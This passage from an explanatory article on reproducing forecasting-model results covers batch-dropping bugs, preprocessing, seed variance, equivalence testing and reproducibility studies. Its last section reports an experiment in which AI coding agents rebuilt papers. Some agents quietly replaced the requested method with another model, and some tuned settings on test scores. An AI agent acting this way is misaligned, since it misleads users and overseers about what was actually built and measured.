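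If every series counts equally, the same group results give N-BEATS-G 12.24 and EXP 12.48. N-BEATS-G is about 2% better under either method, but a reader who took its 12.47 from one paper and EXP's 12.48 from another would see almost no gain. Oreshkin and colleagues could have made this mistake, because the published average for EXP used a different method, but they recomputed it from the results for each group. A rebuilder can do the same whenever a paper reports results by group, which is a good reason to compare the group results before the overall average.

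### The dropped last batch

An error in Informer's code makes the test depend on the batch size, which should have no effect on it. Programs score windows in batches to save time. If the number of windows isn't a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is smaller, and Informer's code discards it.

ETTh2, a sister dataset of ETTh1, has a test period of 2,880 hours. With a horizon of 720 hours, and with the first windows taking their lookback from the validation period, there are 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 test windows. Since

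$$2{,}161=67\times 32+17=4\times 512+113,$$

a batch size of 32 drops 17 windows and a batch size of 512 drops 113. These are always the latest windows in the test period. With a horizon of 336 hours there are 2,545 windows, and a batch size of 512 drops 497 of them, almost a fifth.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on three models while building *TFB*, a forecasting benchmark. Two of them, PatchTST and FEDformer, are networks based on attention, which lets a model weigh different parts of its input. The third, DLinear, is a simple linear model. The table gives each model's MSE on ETTh2 and the number of windows that each batch size drops at a horizon of 336 hours, the horizon used in the paper's worked example.

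| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST's error falls by 17% from the top of the table to the bottom, while FEDformer's falls by 9%. FEDformer has the lower error when the code scores every window, but PatchTST has the lower error at batch sizes of 64 and above, so the ranking depends on how many windows the program handles at once.

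The errors fall so much because the end of the ETTh2 test period is unusually hard to predict. If Qiu and colleagues scored the same trained PatchTST model each time, the 113 windows dropped at a batch size of 128 had an average MSE of about 1.4, nearly four times the average for the remaining windows. Dropping the last batch would matter much less on a dataset with a more typical end to its test period, or with many more test windows.

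Most of the code researchers use today no longer has the error. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official repositories of 16 small or efficient forecasting models in September 2026. Nine score every window. A tenth, S-Mamba, keeps the faulty setting but tests one window at a time, so it skips none. The other six still drop the last batch by default: RTSF, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch.

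The xPatch team deliberately kept the setting to match published baselines, and its instructions point to separate results without it. Time-Series-Library, a widely used collection of forecasting models, has the correct setting too, but according to Shen and colleagues, its maintainers announced in April 2026 that they had stopped maintaining it. Some newer papers address the problem explicitly. For example, *Aurora* (2025), which presents a pre-trained forecasting model, turns the setting off for all its baselines.

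Fixing the code doesn't correct results that were already published. Some teams, including SparseTSF's, have published tables from both before and after the fix, and Ait Yahia and colleagues advise comparing papers only on the later ones. When a paper has no code, someone rebuilding its model often can't tell whether its results came from before or after the fix, especially if its baselines come from older papers. It helps to score the rebuilt model on all windows and then again without the last batch at the likely batch sizes. If the two scores are close, it doesn't matter for that dataset which method the paper used.

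### Preprocessing can reorder the models

Forecasters have long used stronger forms of preprocessing than rescaling, but papers that test neural networks often leave them out. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, measured how much preprocessing choices matter.

They took 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition and considered four steps, each of which could be on or off:

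- a Box-Cox transformation, which shrinks large values more than small ones
- seasonal differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the same point in the previous season
- first differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous step
- standard scaling by the mean and standard deviation

This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They ran each one with 11 models, for about 5.1 million experiments. They fitted the transformations on training data only and converted every forecast back to its original scale before scoring it. They kept the models' other settings fixed so that differences would come from the preprocessing.

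Their main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's MAE by the average error of repeating the value from one season earlier. The table shows results for six of the models when every series gets the same treatment. ETS is a classical smoothing method, XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the MLP is a plain fully connected network.

| Model | No preprocessing | Scaling | First differencing and scaling |
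|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.04 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 |
| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 4.86 | 5.80 |

With scaling alone, the usual choice in benchmarks, PatchTST's error is just over half the MLP's. When differencing is added, the MLP beats PatchTST, and it also beats PatchTST's best result across all 16 combinations (2.48). Galindo Padilha and colleagues argue that PatchTST has an advantage in ordinary benchmarks because it already rescales each window internally (the RevIN step), while the MLP depends on how its data is prepared. The results fit this explanation well, at least for these two models. But differencing doesn't help every model that lacks such a step, and it makes N-BEATS worse.

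Some combinations fail completely. Linear regression with both kinds of differencing and the Box-Cox transformation has a MASE of about 10³⁷. Many M4 series have no seasonal pattern, so differencing them twice mostly amplifies noise, and undoing the Box-Cox transformation then magnifies the errors exponentially.

The study's headline result is that choosing the best combination separately for each series reduces errors by about 27% to 87%, depending on the model. This is much weaker evidence than the table because Galindo Padilha and colleagues choose the best combination for each series by its measured error, so every model improves by definition, as they acknowledge. Even if the 16 combinations were equally good and their errors differed only by independent random noise of 10%, the best would look about 18% better than average.

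The same selection affects the rankings. The MLP, N-BEATS and Informer have the three worst average ranks of the 11 models with scaling alone, but the three best with the best combination for each series. Picking the lowest error helps most when a model's errors vary widely between combinations, so this reversal doesn't show that these three would rank highest if someone had to choose the preprocessing in advance.

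The absolute scores also need caution, because Galindo Padilha and colleagues gave every model a short lookback, only four quarters for the quarterly series. The original N-BEATS combined networks with lookbacks of two to seven times the horizon, or 16 to 56 quarters for those series, and it beat the M4 competition's winner. The poor N-BEATS scores in their study probably reflect the setup more than the model, so they would be a bad target for anyone rebuilding N-BEATS from its paper.

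## How far apart can two correct implementations land?

Even if a rebuilder guesses every missing setting correctly and uses the same test windows as the original paper, the rebuilt model's error will still differ from the published one, because training a neural network involves chance. How large a difference chance can explain depends on the model, the dataset and the number of training runs behind each figure.

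### What a fixed seed controls

Training starts from random weights and goes through the training windows in random order, and some models add more randomness through dropout. Random number generators produce this randomness, and a seed sets where each generator's sequence starts. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) explains that Python, NumPy and PyTorch have separate generators, so a program has to seed each one it uses.

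Fixing the seed makes a rebuild's random numbers repeatable, but it can't make the rebuild match the original, because a different program uses those numbers in a different order. The seed also doesn't control rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run.

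These differences start tiny and grow during training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice, changing only one initial weight between runs, by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. After three passes over the data, the two accuracies were 10 percentage points apart. Both ended near 90%, although the trained networks still differed.

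They also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. Rounding noise alone gave a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the initial weights and 0.26 for all sources together. Fixing the seed on an ordinary GPU therefore removed little of the spread. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) reports a somewhat larger benefit, with a standard deviation of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with varied seeds.

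This is also why the variances from separate sources don't add up to the total. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076 in the loss, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Varying both would give 0.0105 if the effects were independent, but it gave 0.0082. Each figure comes from only five models, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same pattern in image classifiers with 4,000 runs per condition, where varying one source produced as much variance after full training as varying three.

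PyTorch can force most operations to add in a fixed order, but this slows training. Summers and Dinneen measured a slowdown of about 15%, while Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found that training could take more than eight times as long on some GPUs. Even then, the results are repeatable only on the same type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different GPU designs divide the same calculation differently, so they can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions.

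The type of GPU seems to matter less for the average score. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten small image networks on each of three GPU types, and the average accuracies were 62.0%, 62.2% and 62.3%, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.9 points. There is less evidence from forecasting. *TinyCast* (2026) reports that scores from a GPU at reduced precision and a CPU at full precision differed by about 0.001 in two configurations, roughly as much as its scores varied across three seeds.

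Library defaults are more troublesome because they can shift the average result, which training more networks won't correct. For example, an LSTM has a forget gate that sets how much of its memory it keeps at each step. Keras starts this gate's bias at 1, while PyTorch starts it near 0. When the gate's other inputs are close to zero, the LSTM initially keeps about 73% of its memory per step in Keras and 50% in PyTorch. After ten steps, about 4% remains in Keras and 0.1% in PyTorch. Training may close this gap, but anyone rebuilding DeepAR in a different library should set the bias by hand.

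Bugs can also look like hardware effects. In *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks*, Pietrowski and Gajda (2021) reported that a network learned better on a GPU than on a CPU. They retracted the paper when the difference did not appear in PyTorch, and now think it probably came from a bug in the Chainer library.

| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What else helps |
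|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order, dropout | Yes, within the same program and software version | Averaging over runs |
| Order of additions on one GPU | No | Deterministic operations |
| GPU type, or CPU instead of GPU | No | The same hardware |
| Library version | No | The same version |
| Defaults that differ between libraries | No | Setting each value explicitly |

### Measured spread in forecasting models

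Several recent forecasting papers retrain their models with several seeds, usually five. *TStruct* (2026) gives the error for every seed. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025), which presents EntroPE, and *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026), which presents HyperForecast, give means and standard deviations. The table shows some of these papers' smallest and largest spreads, each from five seeds.

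| Model | Dataset | Horizon | Mean MSE | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TStruct | ETTh1 | 720 | 0.427 | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| EntroPE | ETTh1 | 192 | 0.430 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| EntroPE | ETTh1 | 720 | 0.468 | 0.013 | 2.8% |
| HyperForecast | Weather | 192 | 0.188 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| HyperForecast | Weather | 336 | 0.245 | 0.010 | 4.1% |

On an air pollution dataset, HyperForecast's standard deviation reaches 6.5% of the mean. On Electricity, *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) reports a mean MSE of 0.165 for its model, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 2.4%. The standard deviation is typically around 1% or 2% of the mean, but this percentage can differ tenfold between horizons of the same model, so the percentage from one row of a results table isn't a reliable estimate for another.

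How much results vary also depends on the underlying model. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds the same method to several existing forecasters and trains with ten seeds. The standard deviations across seeds reach 0.0128 with Informer but stay below 0.009 with iTransformer, a newer attention-based network.

Simple linear models usually vary less. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by the smallest possible amount barely affects the training of a linear model. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) trained five forecasters with three seeds on 14 datasets. Their DLinear results on Electricity fit this finding, with a mean MSE of 0.1616 and a best of 0.1615. If a rebuilt DLinear misses its published error on Electricity by 2%, it probably has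 a different setting or protocol.

Training also sometimes fails completely. For TimeMixer, another forecaster in that study, the average of the best MSEs on the Exchange dataset was 1.40, but the mean over all runs was 33,705. The calculations below assume roughly normal variation, so they don't apply to such cases. Anyone reimplementing a model should report every run when this happens, since one failure doesn't show that the code is wrong.

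Retuning a model adds variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated the search for settings 20 times with each of three search methods and found that, on average, the choice of settings caused as much variance as the initial weights. None of their five tasks was forecasting. Brigato and colleagues repeated their own search once for several forecasters and found similar errors in most cases, with a few exceptions such as PatchTST on Beijing air quality data.

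Models that forecast by random sampling, like DeepAR, also give different results from run to run when the trained weights stay the same. *SutraNets* (2023) measured this variation separately on Electricity and Traffic, and the differences in ND between five test runs were almost invisible on its plots. Repeating the training and tuning produced larger differences, at least for one of its two models.

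Forecasts can differ even when their scores are similar. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) proposes training each model ten times and measuring how much the forecasts vary, since planners place orders based on individual forecasts. For checking a published error, though, the relevant measure is the spread of the scores.

### Comparing two averages

If a paper reports a mean over *n* runs with standard deviation *s*, and the rebuild has *m* runs with standard deviation *t*, the standard error of the difference between the means is

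$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{t^2}{m}}.$$

TStruct's five errors on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 are 0.424, 0.426, 0.431, 0.428 and 0.424. Their mean is 0.4266 and their standard deviation is 0.0030. Suppose a rebuilder also trains five networks and gets a mean of 0.4306 with a standard deviation of 0.0040. The rebuilt error is 0.0040 higher, or 0.9%, and

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0030^2}{5}+\frac{0.0040^2}{5}}=0.0022.$$

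With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors on each side, from −0.0012 to 0.0092. It includes zero, so chance could explain the difference.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a correct 95% interval only for large samples. *DeepLévy* (2026) trained a version of DeepAR on Bitcoin data with five seeds and reports a mean error of 0.509, a standard deviation of 0.012 and a 95% interval of 0.498 to 0.520. Those limits match a multiplier of 1.96, but five runs require 2.78, which widens the interval to 0.494 to 0.524.

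Some papers use a rougher rule. *Time-Prompt* (2025) treats a gap of 0.0061 as convincing because it exceeds the sum of the two models' standard deviations, 0.0044. If the two standard deviations are equal, this rule requires a gap of two standard deviations regardless of the number of runs. With three runs per model, as in that paper, a conventional test would require about 2.3, so the rule is slightly too lenient. With five runs, the test would require about 1.5, so the rule is too strict.

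A published "±" is worth checking because it may measure the spread across test windows or the spread across seeds. *Hopformer* (2026) reports the two separately. The spread across windows shows how much the difficulty of forecasting changes over time, and it can be large even if every training run gives the same result. A rebuild scored on the same windows should therefore be judged by the spread across seeds.

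The number of seeds can also be misleading. In the default setup of *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic series, all ten seeds use the same trained data generator for each dataset, so the spread across seeds doesn't include variation from training the generator. The *n* in the formula should count complete, independent training runs.

Averaging over horizons reduces the noise. *OLinear* (2025) states that averaging over *M* horizons reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √*M*, which holds if the horizons vary independently and by similar amounts. For TStruct on ETTh1, the average over four horizons has a standard deviation of 0.0007, compared with 0.0030 at the longest horizon. But averaging can also hide a problem, because if the error at one horizon is 0.020 too high, the four-horizon average rises by only 0.005.

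Checking every figure separately can make a correct implementation look wrong. In a table with seven datasets and four horizons, a perfect rebuild would still produce one or two significant differences out of 28 at the 5% level by chance.

### Single runs and the best of several

Many papers report only one run, so they provide no standard deviation to use as *s* in the formula above. For example, *AROpt* (2026) uses the fixed seed 2023 for its main results because earlier code did, although it repeats one benchmark with five seeds in an appendix.

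A rebuilder can assume that the original varies as much as the rebuild and ask whether the published figure looks like one more run. The standard error is then

$$t\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

For the rebuild above, the standard error of the difference is 0.0044 and the 95% interval is ±0.012, or almost 3% of the forecast error. When both papers had five runs, the interval was only ±0.005. Even unlimited runs of the rebuild would only narrow the interval to ±0.008, because the published result comes from a single run.

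The problem is worse if the authors ran the model several times and kept the lowest test error. For normally distributed errors with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected lowest of *k* runs is μ − *c*σ, where *c* grows with *k*. The last two columns show how far a model's best result would typically fall below its average, based on the spreads measured on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720.

| Runs (*k*) | *c* | TStruct | EntroPE |
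|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.3% | 5.2% |

If a paper reported the best of ten EntroPE runs, a correct reimplementation would look 4% to 5% worse on average. Brigato and colleagues measured gaps of a similar size. In only three runs on ETTh1, PatchTST's best MSE, averaged over horizons, was 0.4076, which is 1.6% below its mean of 0.4143.

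*An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) presents DRAGON, a program that searches for good forecasting networks, and treats the seed as a setting to tune. When DRAGON's creators retrained their best networks with 80 other seeds, none beat the chosen one. The error was up to twice as high on quarterly series from the M3 competition and up to five times as high on weekly electricity data. Someone who rebuilt these networks perfectly would almost certainly fail to match the published errors.

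If the paper states *k*, the number of runs from which it reports the best, the rebuilder can make a fair comparison by training more than *k* networks, finding the best test result in every possible group of *k*, and averaging those results. If the paper doesn't state *k*, there is no reliable correction. Choosing a run by its validation error is legitimate, and if the paper did this, the rebuilder should too. This also lowers the expected test error, but by less than choosing by test error does, unless the runs rank in the same order on both.

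### Testing for a match

A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two models perform equally well. With the same standard deviations but two runs of each model instead of five, even a gap of 0.015, or 3.5% of TStruct's error, would not be significant. A rebuilder who trains too few networks could therefore appear to confirm almost any paper.

Lakens (2017), in a primer for psychologists, recommends an equivalence test for this situation. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin Δ, and the rebuilder has to show that it is smaller. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With *D* as the rebuilt mean minus the published one, both of these must hold:

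$$\frac{D+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}>q\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{D-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}<-q,$$

where *q* is the one-sided 5% critical value, here about 1.9. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

In the TStruct example, that interval runs from −0.0002 to 0.0082, so the rebuild fails the equivalence test with a margin of 0.005. The ordinary test found no significant difference, so the evidence shows neither a match nor a mismatch. Because the rebuild would pass with a margin of 0.010, the rebuilder has to choose the margin before seeing the test error.

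*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose a margin, all based on the smallest effect that would matter. For a forecasting paper, it is natural to base the margin on the claimed gain. Suppose TStruct's error were 0.010 lower than that of the best earlier model. With a margin of 0.010, a rebuild could pass after losing nearly the whole gain. With a margin of 0.005, a rebuild that passed would keep about half of it, provided the earlier model's error figure was correct. Requiring half is a convention, and a stricter reader could require more.

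A fixed percentage tolerance can't suit every paper. The 10% that Shen and colleagues allowed for their rebuilds is five times as large as a 2% gain. A rebuilder who only wants to check whether the gain survives needs just the upper limit on the error, since a lower error wouldn't threaten the gain. But an error far below the published one would still be a mismatch that needs explaining.

Checking a small gain can take hundreds of runs. A gain of 0.005 is about 1% of the error in these examples. If the margin is half that gain, and the original and the rebuild truly perform equally well with the same spread, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about 25 runs per side with TStruct's standard deviation of 0.003, and about 460 with EntroPE's 0.013.

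The rebuilder can add runs to only one side of this comparison. Because TStruct has five published runs, even an unlimited number of rebuilt networks with exactly the same mean as those runs could not establish a match within a margin smaller than about 0.0029. If the claimed gain calls for a smaller margin, the rebuilder should report the result as inconclusive and ask the authors for more runs.

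## How closely have rebuilt models matched their papers?

Results are mixed, and success rates depend heavily on what each study counted as a match. The largest study covers machine learning in general. Less evidence exists for forecasting, and it comes mainly from one careful rerun and one experiment with AI agents.

### One programmer, 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without looking at their authors' code. The oldest paper dated from 1984. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%.

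Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with a different standard for each kind of claim. If a paper reported that its method was 700 times faster than an older one, a speed-up of 300 times was enough, because it was of the same order of magnitude. If a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree, so a method that won on 20 datasets had to win again on at least 18. He compared the numbers directly only as a last resort, and then accepted any result that was within 10% of the published figure or better.

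The 63.5% therefore mostly measures how often a paper's conclusions held up. It gives little information about how close the rebuilt error figures were.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and found ten with a statistically significant link to success. The table gives the counts for six of them.

| Feature | Value | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed | one | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
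| | four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Model and training settings | stated | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | not stated | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Emphasis | experiments | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | theory | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Length of program | up to 500 lines | 82 of 103 (80%) |
| | over 1,500 lines | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Pseudocode | detailed, close to real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
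| | none | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | brief list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Hardware needed | one consumer GPU | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| | computer cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The number of readings has by far the strongest link to reproducibility, but it is an awkward predictor because it partly measures the difficulty it is meant to predict. Raff counted how often he read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method, and a programmer naturally rereads a paper more often when its method is hard to implement.

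The settings are more useful, because someone rebuilding a model can check whether the paper reports them before starting. A paper passed if it gave either the final values for each dataset, or the range it searched and how it chose from that range. AdaRDiff would pass under this rule because it gives its search grid, but StateFlow would not, since it names no optimizer or learning rate.

Papers with a brief list of steps were reproduced less often than papers with no pseudocode. Raff notes that such lists often refer the reader to other parts of the paper for the details. Papers without pseudocode may have explained the method properly in the text.

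Two of the other significant features were the number of tables per page, which was associated with success, and the number of equations per page, which was associated with failure. These two had the highest p-values of the ten, so they are the most likely to be chance findings. Testing 26 features at the 5% level should produce one or two of those. The remaining significant features were the paper's topic and whether its authors answered questions.

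The year of publication made no difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. The release of code made no detectable difference either. Raff reproduced 68% of papers with public code and 59% of those without. Because he never used the code, this comparison only tests whether authors who share code also write clearer papers.

Edward Raff's most encouraging result for forecasting is in deep learning, where he reproduced 27 of 28 papers. He warns against reading much into the counts by topic, since he isn't equally expert in all of them. He also chose papers that interested him, and some of the methods were so well known that he could learn them from lecture notes. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, and a reader who has only a month to check a forecasting paper is less likely to succeed.

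### Papers with and without code

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, measured how much access to the code helps reproduce results. They started with 30 highly cited empirical AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that would have required new data or special hardware. They found both code and data for seven of the remaining 22. For the other 15 they found only data, so they wrote the code themselves. They allowed 40 working hours per paper and did not contact the authors.

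Each method on each dataset counted as a separate experiment. An experiment matched the original if it gave the same output, or a different output that led to the same conclusion.

| Available | Papers | All finished experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial matches, 86% of the papers with code were reproduced, compared with 33% of those without. But the sample is small. If code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time.

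The 40-hour time limit also partly explains the 33% figure. For ten of the 15 papers without code, the team ran out of time before finishing all the experiments. Of the five that gave no result, two were too unclear to implement, and the team ran out of time on the other three. The 33% is therefore better read as the share that a competent team can at least partly reproduce in a week. The successes also cover only the experiments that the team finished, and it finished every experiment for just three of the 22 papers.

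Gundersen and colleagues had much less success reproducing results than Raff, partly because they worked to a deadline on papers from all over AI, while he mostly implemented methods he wanted for his own software library. Gundersen's group suspects that his success rate is too high for machine learning as a whole, partly because experience with one method helps with the next.

The problems they list fit what the public forecasting datasets suggest. For five papers, the dataset the team found online didn't match the one described, and four papers didn't explain how they split the data into training, validation and test sets. The team failed to reproduce any paper with either problem. Missing settings did less harm, since the team at least partly reproduced about four of the six papers with that problem. This seems to contradict Raff, but some of the six may have come with code that supplied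 the missing values.

These counts are suggestive at best because they cover so few papers. Gundersen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find the most important problems, but it used 20 problem types to sort 22 papers, and they had no separate papers to test it on. Such a model can fit almost any pattern, so the raw counts are more informative than its weights.

### What a rerun of N-BEATS achieved

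The published N-BEATS forecasts are the medians of forecasts from an ensemble of up to 180 networks, covering six lookback lengths, three loss functions and ten training runs for each combination. Anyone who rebuilds the model has to train the whole ensemble to make a fair comparison.

*Neural Forecasting at Scale* (Chatigny, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2021) gives the training time on M4, a competition dataset of 100,000 series, as around 11,755 hours on one GPU, or 16 months. A table in the paper gives the same number in minutes, which is about 196 hours, or eight days. The table is almost certainly right, because the estimated cost of training N-BEATS on rented hardware is $860, which would be only seven cents an hour over 11,755 hours.

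The N-BEATS code released after the paper isn't exactly the program behind it. N-BEATS came partly from Element AI, which ServiceNow bought in 2021. According to the notes in ServiceNow's repository, the release is a "lighter" version that performs slightly differently, "sometimes better sometimes worse", and ensembles one tenth the size, with one training run for each combination instead of ten, are not significantly less accurate. If so, someone rebuilding the model could get a good first answer in about 20 hours.

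Chatigny and colleagues trained N-BEATS on M4 with the authors' released code, so this was a rerun. They report the overall weighted average (OWA), the competition's main score. It compares a model's errors with those of Naive2, a simple method that adjusts for the season and then repeats the last value:

$$\mathrm{OWA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{sMAPE}}{\mathrm{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\mathrm{MASE}}{\mathrm{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

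An OWA of 0.80 means the model's errors are on average 20% lower than Naive2's. N-BEATS has a generic version and an interpretable version, which separates the trend from the seasonal pattern. The full ensemble combines both versions.

| Version | Source | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | published | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.798 |
| | rerun | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.798 |
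| Interpretable | published | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.797 |
| | rerun | 0.763 | 0.797 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.795 |
| Both combined | published | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.795 |
| | rerun | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.793 |

The overall scores differ from the published ones by 0.3% at most. The scores for single groups differ by up to 2%, but some of these differences cancel out. For example, the generic version is 1.6% worse on yearly series and 1.7% better on quarterly ones, yet its overall score matches the published one to three decimal places.

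This is close to the best result a rebuilder could hope for. The team had working code, and one of its members, Boris Oreshkin, had helped create N-BEATS. Taking the median of so many networks also removes most of the variation between seeds. A single network rebuilt from the paper by outsiders will probably differ by more than 2% in some groups, even if it contains no mistakes.

Two other results from the same paper suggest that a scaling error would affect a rebuild of N-BEATS more than an architectural one. Chatigny and colleagues redesigned the network so that models with different lookbacks share most of their layers, and the combined ensemble scored 0.796, only 0.003 above their rerun of the original. When they kept the original network but divided each series by its largest value, the score rose from 0.793 to 0.806, a change about four times as large. A rebuilder might therefore never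 notice a misread architecture, and could easily blame the network for a 1.6% discrepancy caused by the wrong scaling.

### Four forecasting papers without code

In October 2026, Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test for forecasting. They asked AI agents to reproduce the published forecast errors of RhyMix, StateFlow, AdaRDiff and CoRe.

Papers qualified only if they were first posted in or after June 2026 and reported results on ETTh1 and Traffic at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Each paper also had to give enough training detail, and its model had to train at all four horizons in under one GPU-hour. These last two requirements exclude the models that are hardest to rebuild, which are those described vaguely and those that need a lot of compute.

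The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model. It made three attempts at each paper from each of four starting points. One was the researchers' own toolkit, which contains guidance on forecasting experiments, descriptions of hundreds of methods and datasets, reusable model parts, and shared code for training and evaluation. The others were two existing forecasting codebases, Time-Series-Library and TFB, and an empty folder with PyTorch installed. Each attempt had one GPU and a four-hour limit.

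Each starting point thus had 12 attempts, and each attempt had to produce eight MSE values, one for each of four horizons on each of two datasets, for a total of 96 results per starting point. With the toolkit, 73% of the 96 results (about 70) fell within 10% of the published MSE. With each of the other three starting points, between 21% and 46% did (roughly 20 to 44). Results that an agent never produced count as misses.

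Shen and colleagues judged separately whether each attempt was valid. A script checked that all the required outputs existed, then two reviewing agents worked through a checklist, and a third settled any disagreements. The agents checked that the attempt used the right data split, computed scaling from training data only, scored every test window, reported numbers from actual runs, and did not use test results to choose settings. The error did not have to match the paper's. The researchers also repeated the experiment with parts of the toolkit removed.

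| Starting point | Accepted attempts | Hours per accepted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full toolkit | 12 of 12 | 1.96 |
| Time-Series-Library | 10 of 12 | 2.61 |
| Empty folder | 8 of 12 | 3.50 |
| TFB | 7 of 12 | 2.46 |
| Toolkit without method and dataset descriptions | 8 of 12 | 2.08 |
| Toolkit without shared training and evaluation code | 5 of 12 | 2.24 |
| Toolkit without guidance | 3 of 12 | 5.73 |

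The hours include the time spent on rejected attempts.

Agents that started from TFB did worse than agents that started from scratch, mostly because they replaced the requested method with another one. This is a serious failure for a rebuild because the program still runs and produces plausible forecast errors, but from a different model than the one requested.

Without the toolkit's guidance, agents wrote their own data-loading code, and every rejected attempt split ETTh1 in the wrong place. Without the shared training and evaluation code, agents made mistakes in scoring instead. Besides tuning on test scores, some averaged batch errors without weighting them by batch size. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 720, a batch size of 512 gives four full batches and a last one of 113 windows. A plain average gives that last batch 20% of the weight, although it holds only 5% of the windows.

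These errors were mostly in the protocol and had little to do with settings missing from the papers. Someone rebuilding a forecasting model should probably confirm the data split and the scoring method before spending time on the unstated learning rate.

The 12 accepted attempts with the full toolkit are the most informative, because the reviewers found no such errors in them. About 26 of their 96 results still missed the published MSE by more than 10%. The most likely causes are wrong guesses about the missing settings, mistakes the reviewers overlooked, or something in the original experiments that the papers don't describe.

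A single badly described paper could explain nearly all the misses, because each paper accounts for 24 of the 96 results. The 73% is also a rough estimate of how often rebuilds succeed in general, since it is based on four papers and another four could give a very different figure.

The agents also succeeded partly because they didn't have to write every part themselves. CoRe, for example, applies its new loss to iTransformer and resembles an existing method called FreDF, and the researchers wanted to see whether agents would reuse it. A person who starts from a blank file has no such help, so the empty-folder result, where a third of the attempts failed the review, is a better guide to an ordinary rebuild.

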